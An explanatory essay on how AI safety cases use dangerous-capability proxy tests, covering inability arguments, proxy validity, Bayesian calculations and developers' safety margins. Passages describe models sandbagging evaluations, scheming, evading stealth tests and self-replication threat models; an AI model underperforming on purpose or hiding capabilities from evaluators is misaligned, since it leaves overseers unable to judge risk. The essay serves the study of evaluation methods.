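# How much weight safety arguments should give to AI capability tests never checked against real harm

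## Capability tests that stand in for real harm

Before releasing a new AI model, developers usually test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They often cite low scores as a reason to think the model is safe. The fullest form of this reasoning is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. The simplest version for an AI model is the inability argument, that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with its safeguards removed.

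A developer cannot directly test whether a model lets a novice make a dangerous virus, because that would mean letting a novice try. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that ethical and security objections also rule out trial cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. Developers therefore use capability proxies, which are safe, cheap tests that stand in for the harmful task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these proxies do not always predict what happens in realistic settings, especially where people and AI systems work together. A proxy is unvalidated if nobody has compared its scores with a realistic outcome related to the harm. Many of the tests in use are unvalidated, and people who write and review safety cases disagree about how much a safety argument may rely on them.

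### The inability argument, step by step

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the argument in a form that later writers have built on. It begins with a red team, skilled people who try to get harmful help or behaviour from a model. They list ways that a user, or the model itself, could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained the model. For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot for detailed instructions for a bioweapon, or a model might earn money and copy itself across the internet until it had built up substantial resources.

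For each strategy, the red team then designs a proxy task. Clymer and colleagues pair the terrorist's request with a set of questions about bioweapon development, which a model passes if it gets more than half right. They pair the self-copying model with the much smaller job of using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The argument assumes that any model able to carry out the strategy can also do the proxy task, so a developer can conclude that a model that fails the task can't carry out the strategy. A model that passes may still be harmless. But if a model could carry out the strategy without any of the abilities the task measures, failing the task doesn't prove that it can't.

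The next step is to show that the model fails even when the testers try hard to make it succeed. One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks one is harder because models can do much better with careful prompting and a more advanced model might underperform on purpose. Testers therefore need elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show its full ability. Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which the red team does the proxy tasks itself and trains the model on the demonstrations. They concede that this can miss capabilities, because the model might be able to succeed by a route the demonstrations don't show, or there might be too little training data.

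Developers differ in how hard they try to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities before testing it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers first trained a model to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology. They built a dataset on debugging laboratory protocols because early experiments had shown that the model trailed human experts most in that skill. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a lighter effort for a coding model. Meta tuned the prompts and settings but did no malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a considerable assumption for a model whose weights are public. Meta plans to explore such fine-tuning in later evaluations.

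The argument needs two more premises. The model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or other people modify it. And the red team must be roughly as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies. If all the premises hold, the model could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting. Clymer and colleagues rate the resulting evidence as potentially strong but expect the argument to stop working as models improve, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

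Better elicitation does not support the premise that links the proxy tasks to the strategy. Clymer and colleagues write that the red team chose tasks "intended to be such that" a model that fails them cannot carry out the strategy, but the argument works only if the tasks actually have that property. They give much more guidance on drawing out a model's best performance than on showing that the tasks have this property.

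Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that such harm would require both awareness of its own situation and stealth on a par with the most skilled humans, and that proxy tasks indicated the model did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a six-person outside team, gives two counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires both abilities. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Neither event involved stealth, so they show that severe harm can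 get past ordinary oversight by a route that a stealth test does not measure. Because both were accidents, they do not show that a scheming model could cause similar harm at will.

### How the cyber template handles the link

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) treats the link between capability tests and real harm as a separate part of the argument. The template covers offensive hacking and is structured as a tree, with broad claims broken into narrower ones until evidence can support them. It also records "defeaters", known ways in which a claim could fail. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Below it are risk models, each defined by an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the system raises a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical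 national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. One set tests finding weaknesses and the other tests exploiting them.

Goemans and colleagues link the risk model to the test results with a claim that the tasks and their pass marks are adequate, so that a model scoring below the pass marks gives no cause for concern about that risk model. They count the tasks as adequate if they resemble the necessary steps of the real attack, or if they strongly predict success at those steps for some other reason. The pass mark is adequate if scores on either side of it correspond to real differences in how useful the model is to an attacker. Evaluators can't tell whether a pass mark of, say, 40 per cent does this unless they know how non-experts and apprentices would score on the same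 challenges using only internet search.

The template allows several kinds of evidence for these claims. Developers can run experiments with people of the relevant skill levels, ask experts to estimate how a given attacker would perform, or use "prediction evals", which check how well someone can forecast whether test results will carry over to untried conditions. Goemans and colleagues consider experiments the ideal basis for a pass mark, but note that volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. The experiments they describe measure how well people do on the proxy task, but don't compare that task with a real attack. A developer could therefore fill in this part of the template with human baselines and expert opinion without validating the proxy.

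Two defeaters concern the choice of tasks. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model happens to do badly, and separate scores may miss abilities that appear only when a model combines several skills. The proposed remedy is outside validation of the choice of tasks. Goemans and colleagues assume, without support, that only the tasks and pass marks determine whether a proxy is adequate. They also concede in their conclusion that an inability case is less credible without reliable data on how well people perform with AI help.

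Meta's cyber tests are the kind the template describes. Its coding model solved 10 of 40 capture-the-flag challenges when given ten attempts at each. It did not take over any of ten practice machines, though it completed 41 per cent of the intermediate steps on average. Meta calls these tests "partial proxies" because they include neither a realistic corporate network nor defenders who respond to an intrusion.

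### Face validity, external validity and validation against an outcome

Psychologists have long faced this problem because they also measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and some of their ideas apply here. A test has face validity if it looks to a knowledgeable person as if it measures what it is meant to measure. A hard virology exam has face validity as a test of whether a model could help someone make a virus. Face validity counts for something because an expert can at least throw out a test that has nothing to do with the harm. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test setting, though the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its own definition of the term. A hacking score from a network without defenders has external validity only to the extent that the model would do about as well against a defended network.

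Validating a test against an outcome means comparing its scores with a separate measurement of that outcome. Specialists call this criterion validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines it as correlation between a score and an external criterion, and calls it "predictive" only when the score forecasts performance in real use. Dangerous capabilities often have no such criterion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies several other kinds of validity to its evidence but leaves out criterion validity because no gold-standard measure has been established.

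Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way around the obstacle. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions and calculate how similar any two of them are. They would then check whether scores on the proxy predict performance on similar safe tasks before extending the prediction to the dangerous task. The paper gives an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example of a sufficient result. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for, so a proxy could meet this standard and leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. The final step, from safe tasks to the dangerous one, would still be extrapolation, but a proxy that met the standard would have far more evidence behind it than most tests have today.

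Checks of this kind are uncommon in AI testing generally. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 53.4 per cent presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 31.2 per cent included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Most of these benchmarks are unrelated to weapons or hacking, so the figures describe the wider field.

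### From a virology question to a weapon

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist, suggests treating AI safety tests as laboratory experiments and asking two questions from graduate school: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? A Western blot, for instance, shows how much of a given protein cells contain. If treated cells contain less of it, a researcher may want to say that the treatment suppresses production, but the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. The experiment is sound, but it doesn't establish that claim. The same two questions apply to each step between a biology test and a biological weapon.

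The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is a multiple-choice test. Each question presents four to ten statements about practical laboratory virology, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, since four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's Beam model scored 52 per cent on the 107 questions that need no images, against 21.1 per cent for human experts. This score measures the ability to pick out true statements about virology from a list. Batalis doubts that this is the same as knowing the material, since many people who could not name the capital of Laos unprompted would find it among London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Reflection AI cautions that the test does not directly assess laboratory execution,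 or how far the model's help improves a user's work. Beam did well on the test, so the result could not support an argument that the model is safe because it lacks the capability, and the company bases its low risk rating on a comparison with other open models.

Troubleshooting a protocol comes closer to laboratory work. ProtocolQA, one of the tests Meta used, adds errors to published protocols and uses multiple-choice questions to measure whether a model can spot them. Treating a high score as evidence of potential harm assumes that the model could also help someone whose experiment has failed for unknown reasons. Batalis singles out this inference as one the evidence does not directly support. An experiment can fail because a reagent has spoiled, even when the written protocol is correct, and the user may not think to mention the reagent.

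Some studies test people instead of models, but even these may measure only what people write. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. CSIS notes that this finding is about writing protocols, not producing anything.

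*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes gains in knowledge from "real uplift", where a beginner becomes able to perform a complex technical task competently. Measuring real uplift requires an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one with 153 novices, reasoning that existing biology benchmarks do not capture hands-on skill. The trial measures laboratory success directly, but using it as evidence about real harm still requires assuming that the participants, mostly undergraduates, resemble determined attackers and that the tasks resemble making a dangerous pathogen.

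Nobody measures the last step between scoring well on the virology test and causing real harm. Someone who can grow a virus must still obtain the right materials and turn the virus into a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* raises the objection that current tests leave out such physical bottlenecks, though Epoch AI is unsure how strong the objection is. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, describes the relation between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question in its *2025 in Review*.

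Because of these gaps, a model that passes a test may look more dangerous than it is if the test leaves out laboratory work. A model may also look safer than it is because it failed a test that left out some way it could help, and this error can invalidate an inability argument.

There are five main ways to treat a low score on an unvalidated proxy. A developer can accept the score as evidence of inability, reasoning that a model that fails an easier test will also fail to cause the harm. It can use the score but add a safety margin, acting well before results reach the level it believes is dangerous. It can presume that the model has the capability, and apply the matching safeguards, whenever testing cannot rule the capability out. A reviewer can require corroboration from red-teaming or human trials before counting the score, or give the score no weight as evidence of inability.

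## Counting a low score when the test is easier than the harm

The most permissive of these views accepts a low score as evidence of inability even though nobody has compared the test with a realistic outcome. Its best defence is that if a harmful project requires the ability to do a certain task, a model that can't do the task can't carry out the project. This follows logically, without a trial. Similarly, a model that fails a task plainly easier than causing the harm will presumably be unable to cause the harm.

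A high score on a test that is easier than the harm proves little, because causing the harm also takes skills that the test leaves out. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay from August 2024, calls this a "weird one-directionality". The essay imagines an AI company running a series of biology tests. Its model does well on a hard knowledge test, but this doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous, because making a weapon takes more than recalling facts. The company then tests the model on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, using a test like one built by the start-up FutureHouse, and it scores well below PhD-level researchers. The essay argues that the company can now release the model, because a model that can't cope with real protocols probably won't be much help to a terrorist. A good score would have left the question open, since a layperson might not know what to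 ask or might lack the manual skill to follow the advice. Epoch AI has likewise remarked that low scores are more reassuring than high scores are alarming.

Ruling out a capability also requires less of a test than measuring how dangerous a strong model is. The developer needs to know only that models with the lowest scores are harmless, not how risk changes as scores rise, which only a comparison with outcomes could show. Developers can then screen out weak models with cheap tests and run the expensive ones only on models that pass. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a review of developers' testing practices, accepts easier tests and even weak elicitation, as long as the developer is running the full test properly by the time a model becomes dangerous.

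### How developers came to argue from low scores

ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, made an early version of the argument in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The group wanted to know whether AI agents could gain resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, an ability it called autonomous replication and adaptation. It gave four simple agents built on GPT-4 and Claude twelve tasks that were easier than this kind of replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. *ARC Evals new report*, a post on the results, concluded that casual users without access to fine-tuning were highly unlikely to come close to the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. The group did not extend this conclusion to later models, and warned that its tests could not rule out replication by near-future agents.

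Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote the idea into policy the same year. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, describes tests made of "simpler precursors" to full autonomous replication. One of the five example tasks was to write a worm that spreads to almost undefended machines, and another was to add an administrator's page to a piece of web software. Anthropic aimed for tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. This rule was stricter than necessary if full autonomous replication required all five tasks. Failing any one would then be enough to rule it out, yet a model could fail two and still meet the threshold. Anthropic set the threshold there to leave a buffer.

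Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched a safety case for a current system along the same lines, adding that a developer must explain why a system below the chosen thresholds is safe enough. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this practice "bottleneck assessments". Experts name a capability whose absence prevents severe harm, and evaluators check whether the model has it. If the model lacks one or more of these capabilities, the developer may conclude that the risk is low enough even before it adds safeguards.

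The argument works only for models that fail the test, and such models were already becoming rarer. LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse suite that contains the protocol test, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 per cent at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. The essay's grounds for releasing a model no longer held within weeks of the essay's publication. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer in early 2025 that inability arguments would fail over the next year. His prediction has come true for SecureBio's virology test, on which Reflection AI's Beam model scored more than twice as high as the human experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version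 3.4, is built around risk reports.

A low score is stronger evidence that a model can't help with the harm when the test is easier, but models soon pass easy tests. Evaluators who switch to a harder test get low scores again. Those scores are weaker evidence, because a model might fail a very hard test and still be able to help with the harm.

### Necessary steps and skills that go with the harm

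The logical defence works only when the test measures a necessary step towards the harm. Many tests instead measure a skill that tends to be present in models or people who could cause the harm. Goemans and colleagues accept both kinds of test in their cyber template, but each kind needs different support. To show that a step is necessary, a developer has to argue that no route to the harm avoids it. To show that a skill is associated with the harm, the developer needs data on how the two vary together, and nobody has collected that data for an unvalidated proxy.

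A low score on a test that merely correlates with a harmful ability can become misleading when training changes. Suppose that biology exam scores and the ability to guide laboratory work have risen together from one model to the next. They may have done so only because each model was larger and learned from more text. A company that trains a model heavily on laboratory records and hardly at all on textbooks could then produce a useful laboratory guide with a poor exam score. If the exam tested a step necessary for guiding laboratory work, no change in training could produce such a model.

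*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out what a full argument would require. Evaluators would draw a graph of the capabilities that lead to the harm, with arrows showing how they depend on or influence one another. They would write tasks for each capability, estimate the chance that the model can do each one, and combine the estimates. Most evaluations don't include such a graph. Evaluators must also either test every capability in it or be confident that poor results on the tests they ran predict poor results on the rest. The second option relies on correlation between test results rather than on the tested capabilities being necessary for the harm, and the paper notes that the transfer of capability between related tasks is often not straightforward.

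*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) separates direct from indirect arguments. A direct argument relies on measuring the dangerous action itself, such as showing with 99 per cent confidence that a model's attempts at manipulation succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time on every task. An indirect argument relies on evidence that the model lacks a skill the action is thought to require, such as strategic planning or an understanding of what other people believe. The indirect argument is only as good as the claim that the action requires that skill.

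The industry's methods link tests to harm through both necessity, as in bottleneck assessments, and correlation. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. The Forum recommends using general tests of mathematics, science and problem-solving for this comparison because they correlate with performance in specialised fields. These tests can reasonably identify models far behind the leaders, but a high mathematics score isn't necessary to commit a biological attack.

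If a test measures a necessary step, everyone who can do the dangerous thing should pass it. The virology test does badly by this standard, because human experts got only about a fifth of the questions right, and presumably most of them can grow a virus. Part of the reason is the all-or-nothing marking, under which a model could score poorly and still know enough to guide someone through the work.

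Calling a test "plainly easier" than the harm needs similar care. Anthropic judged difficulty by the hours a human expert would need, but models and people are not good and bad at the same things. A programmer would find writing the administrator's page easier than autonomous replication. A model might conceivably fail at the page and still manage to copy itself, because replication does not involve writing that kind of page. The inference is safest when the harmful project includes the test task, or something very like it.

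### Where the inference can break

Whether a step is necessary depends on the route to harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, experts agree that thinking up novel biological threats is a bottleneck, but a model that fails at it may still contribute in ways that nobody evaluated. Someone who wants to copy a known pathogen, for example, doesn't need to think up a new one. DeepMind's scheming safety case had the same problem with its premise that stealth is necessary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* traces that premise to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. It finds that the premise rests on an intuitive analogy, although DeepMind had cited threat modelling and examples.

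As a partial answer for hacking, Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test at least the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with worse ones. This applies the argument from easier tasks to whole scenarios. It fails if the easiest scenario is missing from the list, and they concede that developers may be unable to foresee new kinds of attack. For those, they rely on monitoring after release.

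Other people may supply the skill that the model lacks. The essay on harder tests mentions pipetting, which takes months to learn from experienced scientists and which terrorists therefore can't easily pick up. A reader who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern replied that this was a weak defence, and added that someone who already knew how could teach a layperson. People can also supply the plan. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* treats the ability to reason about scheming as a prerequisite for harm from a scheming model, but points out that a malicious person could fine-tune a model to plant weaknesses in critical software even if the model could never have devised the plan. Attackers could also pair a model that produces good ideas with another that handles the details. Developers can strengthen their argument by testing for a skill that is scarce among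 likely attackers, but the argument then depends on that scarcity, which no test of the model can check.

Weak elicitation causes a different failure, in which the model has a skill that the testers don't see. Apollo Research, another testing group, has observed that models which fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with them, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). In FutureHouse's study of protocol troubleshooting, the human experts could use tools and the models could not, so some of the gap between their scores may have come from the set-up. Google's Project Zero security team found that a newer model with better tools scored 71 per cent on a set of software-weakness tests on which an older model had scored 2 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail a bottleneck test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. Well-resourced attackers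 may have an advantage even at the time of the test. Goemans and colleagues note that a state could hold a private collection of software vulnerabilities and use it to train the model on better examples than the evaluators had.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites work in which leading models underperformed selectively when told to, and some did so as part of spontaneous scheming. The paper tries out a check that neuropsychologists use to detect faked impairment. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers scores at chance, so someone who scores far below chance must know them and be avoiding them. Small language models told to underperform favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the check would tend to miss such models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*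 (2025) points out that if sandbagging goes unnoticed, evaluators will underestimate how much harm a model could do.

Developers can argue that a model is unable to sandbag, that they would have caught it planning to, or that fine-tuning on good examples would have exposed any skill it was hiding. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that the first argument is circular when the test measures the abilities that sandbagging requires, so developers can't use it there. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found no proof that the model had not sandbagged.

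Weak elicitation and sandbagging would also make a low score on a validated test misleading, so they are not special reasons to discount unvalidated tests. The other two objections apply to unvalidated tests in particular, because comparing a test with a realistic outcome could reveal a route to harm that the test overlooked, or show that people can easily supply the skill the model lacks.

### A calculation with a doubtful link

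A calculation with invented numbers shows how much doubt about the link between test and harm matters. The reviewers of DeepMind's case considered putting figures on its evidence but decided against it, because the choices would have been highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. They instead reported moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on the company's stealth tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant stealth in real use.

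Let v be the chance that the test tracks the harm. If it does, an incapable model gets a low score with probability 0.95 and a capable model with probability 0.05. If it doesn't, the score has nothing to do with the harm, and either kind of model gets a low score with probability 0.5. Averaging over the two possibilities gives:

P(low score, if incapable) = 0.95v + 0.5(1 − v)

P(low score, if capable) = 0.05v + 0.5(1 − v)

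Suppose the evaluators start with a 20 per cent chance that the model is capable. By Bayes' rule, the chance after a low score is 0.2 times the probability that a capable model scores low, divided by the sum of that product and 0.8 times the probability that an incapable model scores low. When v is 1, this is 0.01/0.77, or about 1.3 per cent. When v is 0.9, it is about 2.6 per cent, so a one-in-ten doubt about the link doubles the remaining chance that the model is capable. When v is 0.5, it is about 8.7 per cent.

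The last figure partly supports those who accept low scores. Even if the link between the test and real harm has only an even chance of holding, a low score cuts the estimated chance of a dangerous capability by more than half. But the estimate remains far above the 1.3 per cent that a reader would get by taking the test at face value.

In practice v depends on several premises. A bottleneck test requires that the experts picked a real bottleneck, that no other route goes around it, and that nobody can supply the missing skill. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares two ways of combining doubts about such premises, which are multiplying the probabilities that they are true and adding the probabilities that they are false. If each of the three premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, multiplying gives a v of about 0.73 and adding gives 0.70. With v at 0.73,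 a low score leaves about a 4.9 per cent chance that the model is capable. That is nearly four times the risk that the test seems to show, even though a developer could find each premise quite convincing.

Weak elicitation affects a different part of the calculation by making a capable model more likely to score low. If the chance of that is 0.3 instead of 0.05, a model that scores low still has a 7.3 per cent chance of being capable, even when the link between the test and the harm is certain.

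### Why more tests of the same kind do not remove the doubt

A developer who worries about v might run many more tests. Suppose, most generously, that the tests are jointly perfect whenever the link holds, so that incapable models always score low and capable ones never do. Suppose also that if the link fails, it fails for every test, and the results are then all low or all high with equal probability, whatever the model can do.

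If v, the probability that the link holds, is 0.5, low scores on every test can arise in three ways. The first is that the link holds and the model is incapable, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The second is that the link fails, the model is incapable and the scores are low by chance, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The third is that the link fails, the model is capable and the scores are low by chance, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. These add up to 0.65, and the model is capable only in the third case, so the probability that it is capable given low scores is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7 per cent. For any value of v, this probability is 0.1(1 − v)/(0.5 + 0.3v).

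| Chance that the tests track the harm (v) | Chance of capability after one low score | Limit when any number of such tests agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 7.7% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |

At v = 0.5, the first ordinary test lowers the chance of capability from 20 to 8.7 per cent, and an unlimited number of further perfect tests would lower it by only one more percentage point. Agreement among the tests makes the link a little more credible, reducing the chance that it has failed from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent. But if the link has failed, the scores carry no information and the chance of capability is still 20 per cent. The remaining 7.7 per cent is 20 per cent of that 38 per cent.

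The tests count as "of the same kind" because they are assumed to fail together. Five multiple-choice quizzes on virology all test written knowledge. If written knowledge has little to do with helping a novice in a laboratory, a model with poor written knowledge will still do badly on all five, and a sixth quiz will only repeat the result. If irrelevant tests instead gave independent, random results, ten of them would all come out low only about once in a thousand times, so ten low scores would be good evidence that the tests were relevant. Real test suites probably fall between these extremes, and a suite with many tests can look more varied than it is. The reviewers of DeepMind's case judged its stealth evaluations less independent than their number suggested.

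Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, work through the same problem with witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. They suppose that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that witnesses choose the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start out even, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Beyond a certain point, extra witnesses lower it, because ordinary witnesses make so many mistakes that agreement among many of them suggests something is wrong with the line-up. The calculation above assumes that tests make no mistakes when the link holds, so the chance there levels off but doesn't fall.

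More generally, *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that anyone claiming a catastrophe is unlikely should account for the chance that their argument is flawed. The overall risk is the risk if the argument is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by the probability of that case. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the report's calculation would not help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

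If a developer initially puts the chance that a model can cause the harm at 20 per cent, low scores on more tests of the same kind could bring that estimate below 1 per cent only if the developer was already more than 92 per cent sure that the tests track the harm. Reasoning alone might justify that much confidence when the harmful project clearly includes the test task and attackers can't get the skill elsewhere. If the test only measures a related skill, the developer would need other evidence, such as a trial of what people achieve with the model's help.

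## Keeping the score but adding a safety margin

A developer without that further evidence can still use the score if it adds a safety margin by acting well before the score reaches the level thought to mark danger. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge to carry several times the heaviest load they expect. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend that AI evaluators also use safety margins to allow for untested risks, unstable models and conditions of use that differ from the test.

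A safety margin helps because the developer doesn't need to know exactly where danger begins, only that it doesn't begin below the score at which the developer acts. If the developer's estimate of the danger point is ten points too high and the margin is 20 points, it still acts ten points before the real danger point. Acting early also leaves time to build safeguards before a dangerous model exists.

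### How developers build a margin

The simplest method is to set the pass mark below the level of a human expert. If a model needs expert knowledge to guide a novice, a developer could act when the model reaches, say, three quarters of the experts' score. Actual pass marks can be less cautious. According to the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the model was tested, Anthropic set the mark on SecureBio's virology test at the experts' average of 22.1 per cent, which left no margin. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, a model had to match or beat experts on more than 80 per cent. If matching experts means matching their average, an ordinary expert might do so on only about half of the questions. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of the 33, and Anthropic called this well below the threshold of concern.

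To meet the threshold, a model had to reach human level on all four of the tasks taken from LAB-Bench. Opus 4 did so on three but fell well short at interpreting figures. Requiring human level on every task makes the threshold harder to reach, which is the opposite of a safety margin unless an attacker would need the model's help to interpret figures.

Anthropic set a wider margin for two long virology tasks, in which an AI agent designs the workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. A score below 50 per cent would help rule out the dangerous capability, a score above 80 per cent would help rule it in, and anything between called for more evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 55 and 63.5 per cent. Anthropic described the model as below the rule-in mark, though both scores were also too high to help rule the capability out. Anthropic had other evidence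 about Sonnet 4, but a 30-point margin adds no safety if the developer judges a model by the upper mark.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) is built around capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. For its main thresholds, Google also defines lower "alert thresholds" as early warnings that a model might cross the main threshold before the next full assessment. The framework gives no figure for the distance between them. Google may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress is too fast for its "safety buffer". In April 2026, it added a lower tier of capability levels for significant but less severe risks, with proportionate safeguards.

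When a model triggers an alert, Google first assesses how close it is to the main threshold. If Google judges the model still distant and the risk acceptable, it may move the alert instead of adding safeguards. An earlier edition, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, likewise let the company respond with more precise tests instead of a pause. Moving an alert is reasonable when outcome data show that it was a false alarm, but a developer using an unvalidated proxy has only its own judgement to rely on.

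A third kind of margin allows for people who get more out of a model than its testers did. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated a model as over the threshold if improvements costing less than 1 per cent of its training cost could take it there. The policy also counted one success in ten tries as a pass, because Anthropic expected that such a model could easily become more reliable. Google tries to test models with the tools and computing time that later users are likely to give them. These allowances may need to be very large, given how much a newer model and better tools raised Project Zero's results. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve developers with published policies used capability thresholds in December 2025, and seven addressed how to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing.

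Developers can also test at fixed steps of capability, so that no model gets far past the threshold before its next test. In 2023 Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. It aimed for tests that would trigger at one sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model. A model that just missed the trigger would have almost four times as much effective compute by the next test. It would need six times as much to be dangerous, so it would still be below the danger point by a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

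To set a pass mark that gives a sixfold buffer, evaluators must know how a model with one-sixth the effective compute of a dangerous model would score. Nobody had a dangerous model to work back from. Anthropic chose half the tasks as a cautious pass mark rather than deriving the mark from the factor of six. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic conceded that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

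In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1 per cent allowance because, according to the changelog in its current policy, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. At the time, it kept the fourfold step but extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 2026, sets no numerical buffer. It requires risk reports every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does ask developers for a safety margin.

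### What a point on the scale is worth

These margins are measured in test points or computing power, but they are meant to limit harm. The protection a 20-point margin gives is unknown until someone establishes how harm changes over those 20 points.

Suppose a developer believes danger begins at a score of 80 per cent and acts at 60 to leave a margin. It would tolerate up to an 8 per cent chance that a novice, using the model without safeguards, completes a dangerous project. Here are two invented curves relating the score to that chance. On the first, the chance is always a tenth of the score. On the second, it is 1 per cent for any score below 55 and 20 per cent for any score at 55 or above.

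| Model's score | Novice's chance, straight line | Novice's chance, step at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 1% |
| 54% | 5.4% | 1% |
| 59% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 80% | 8% | 20% |

If the straight line is right, the margin is ample. A model that scores just under 60 triggers no action and gives a novice a chance of just under 6 per cent. Even if the next model jumps to 75 before anyone tests it, the chance is 7.5 per cent, which the developer would still tolerate. If the step is right, the same margin is useless, because a model that scores 59 triggers no action but gives a novice a 20 per cent chance, two and a half times what the developer would accept. The developer sees the same score in both cases, and asking the model more questions of the same kind won't show which curve is right. Acting at 50 would catch this step but miss one at 45.

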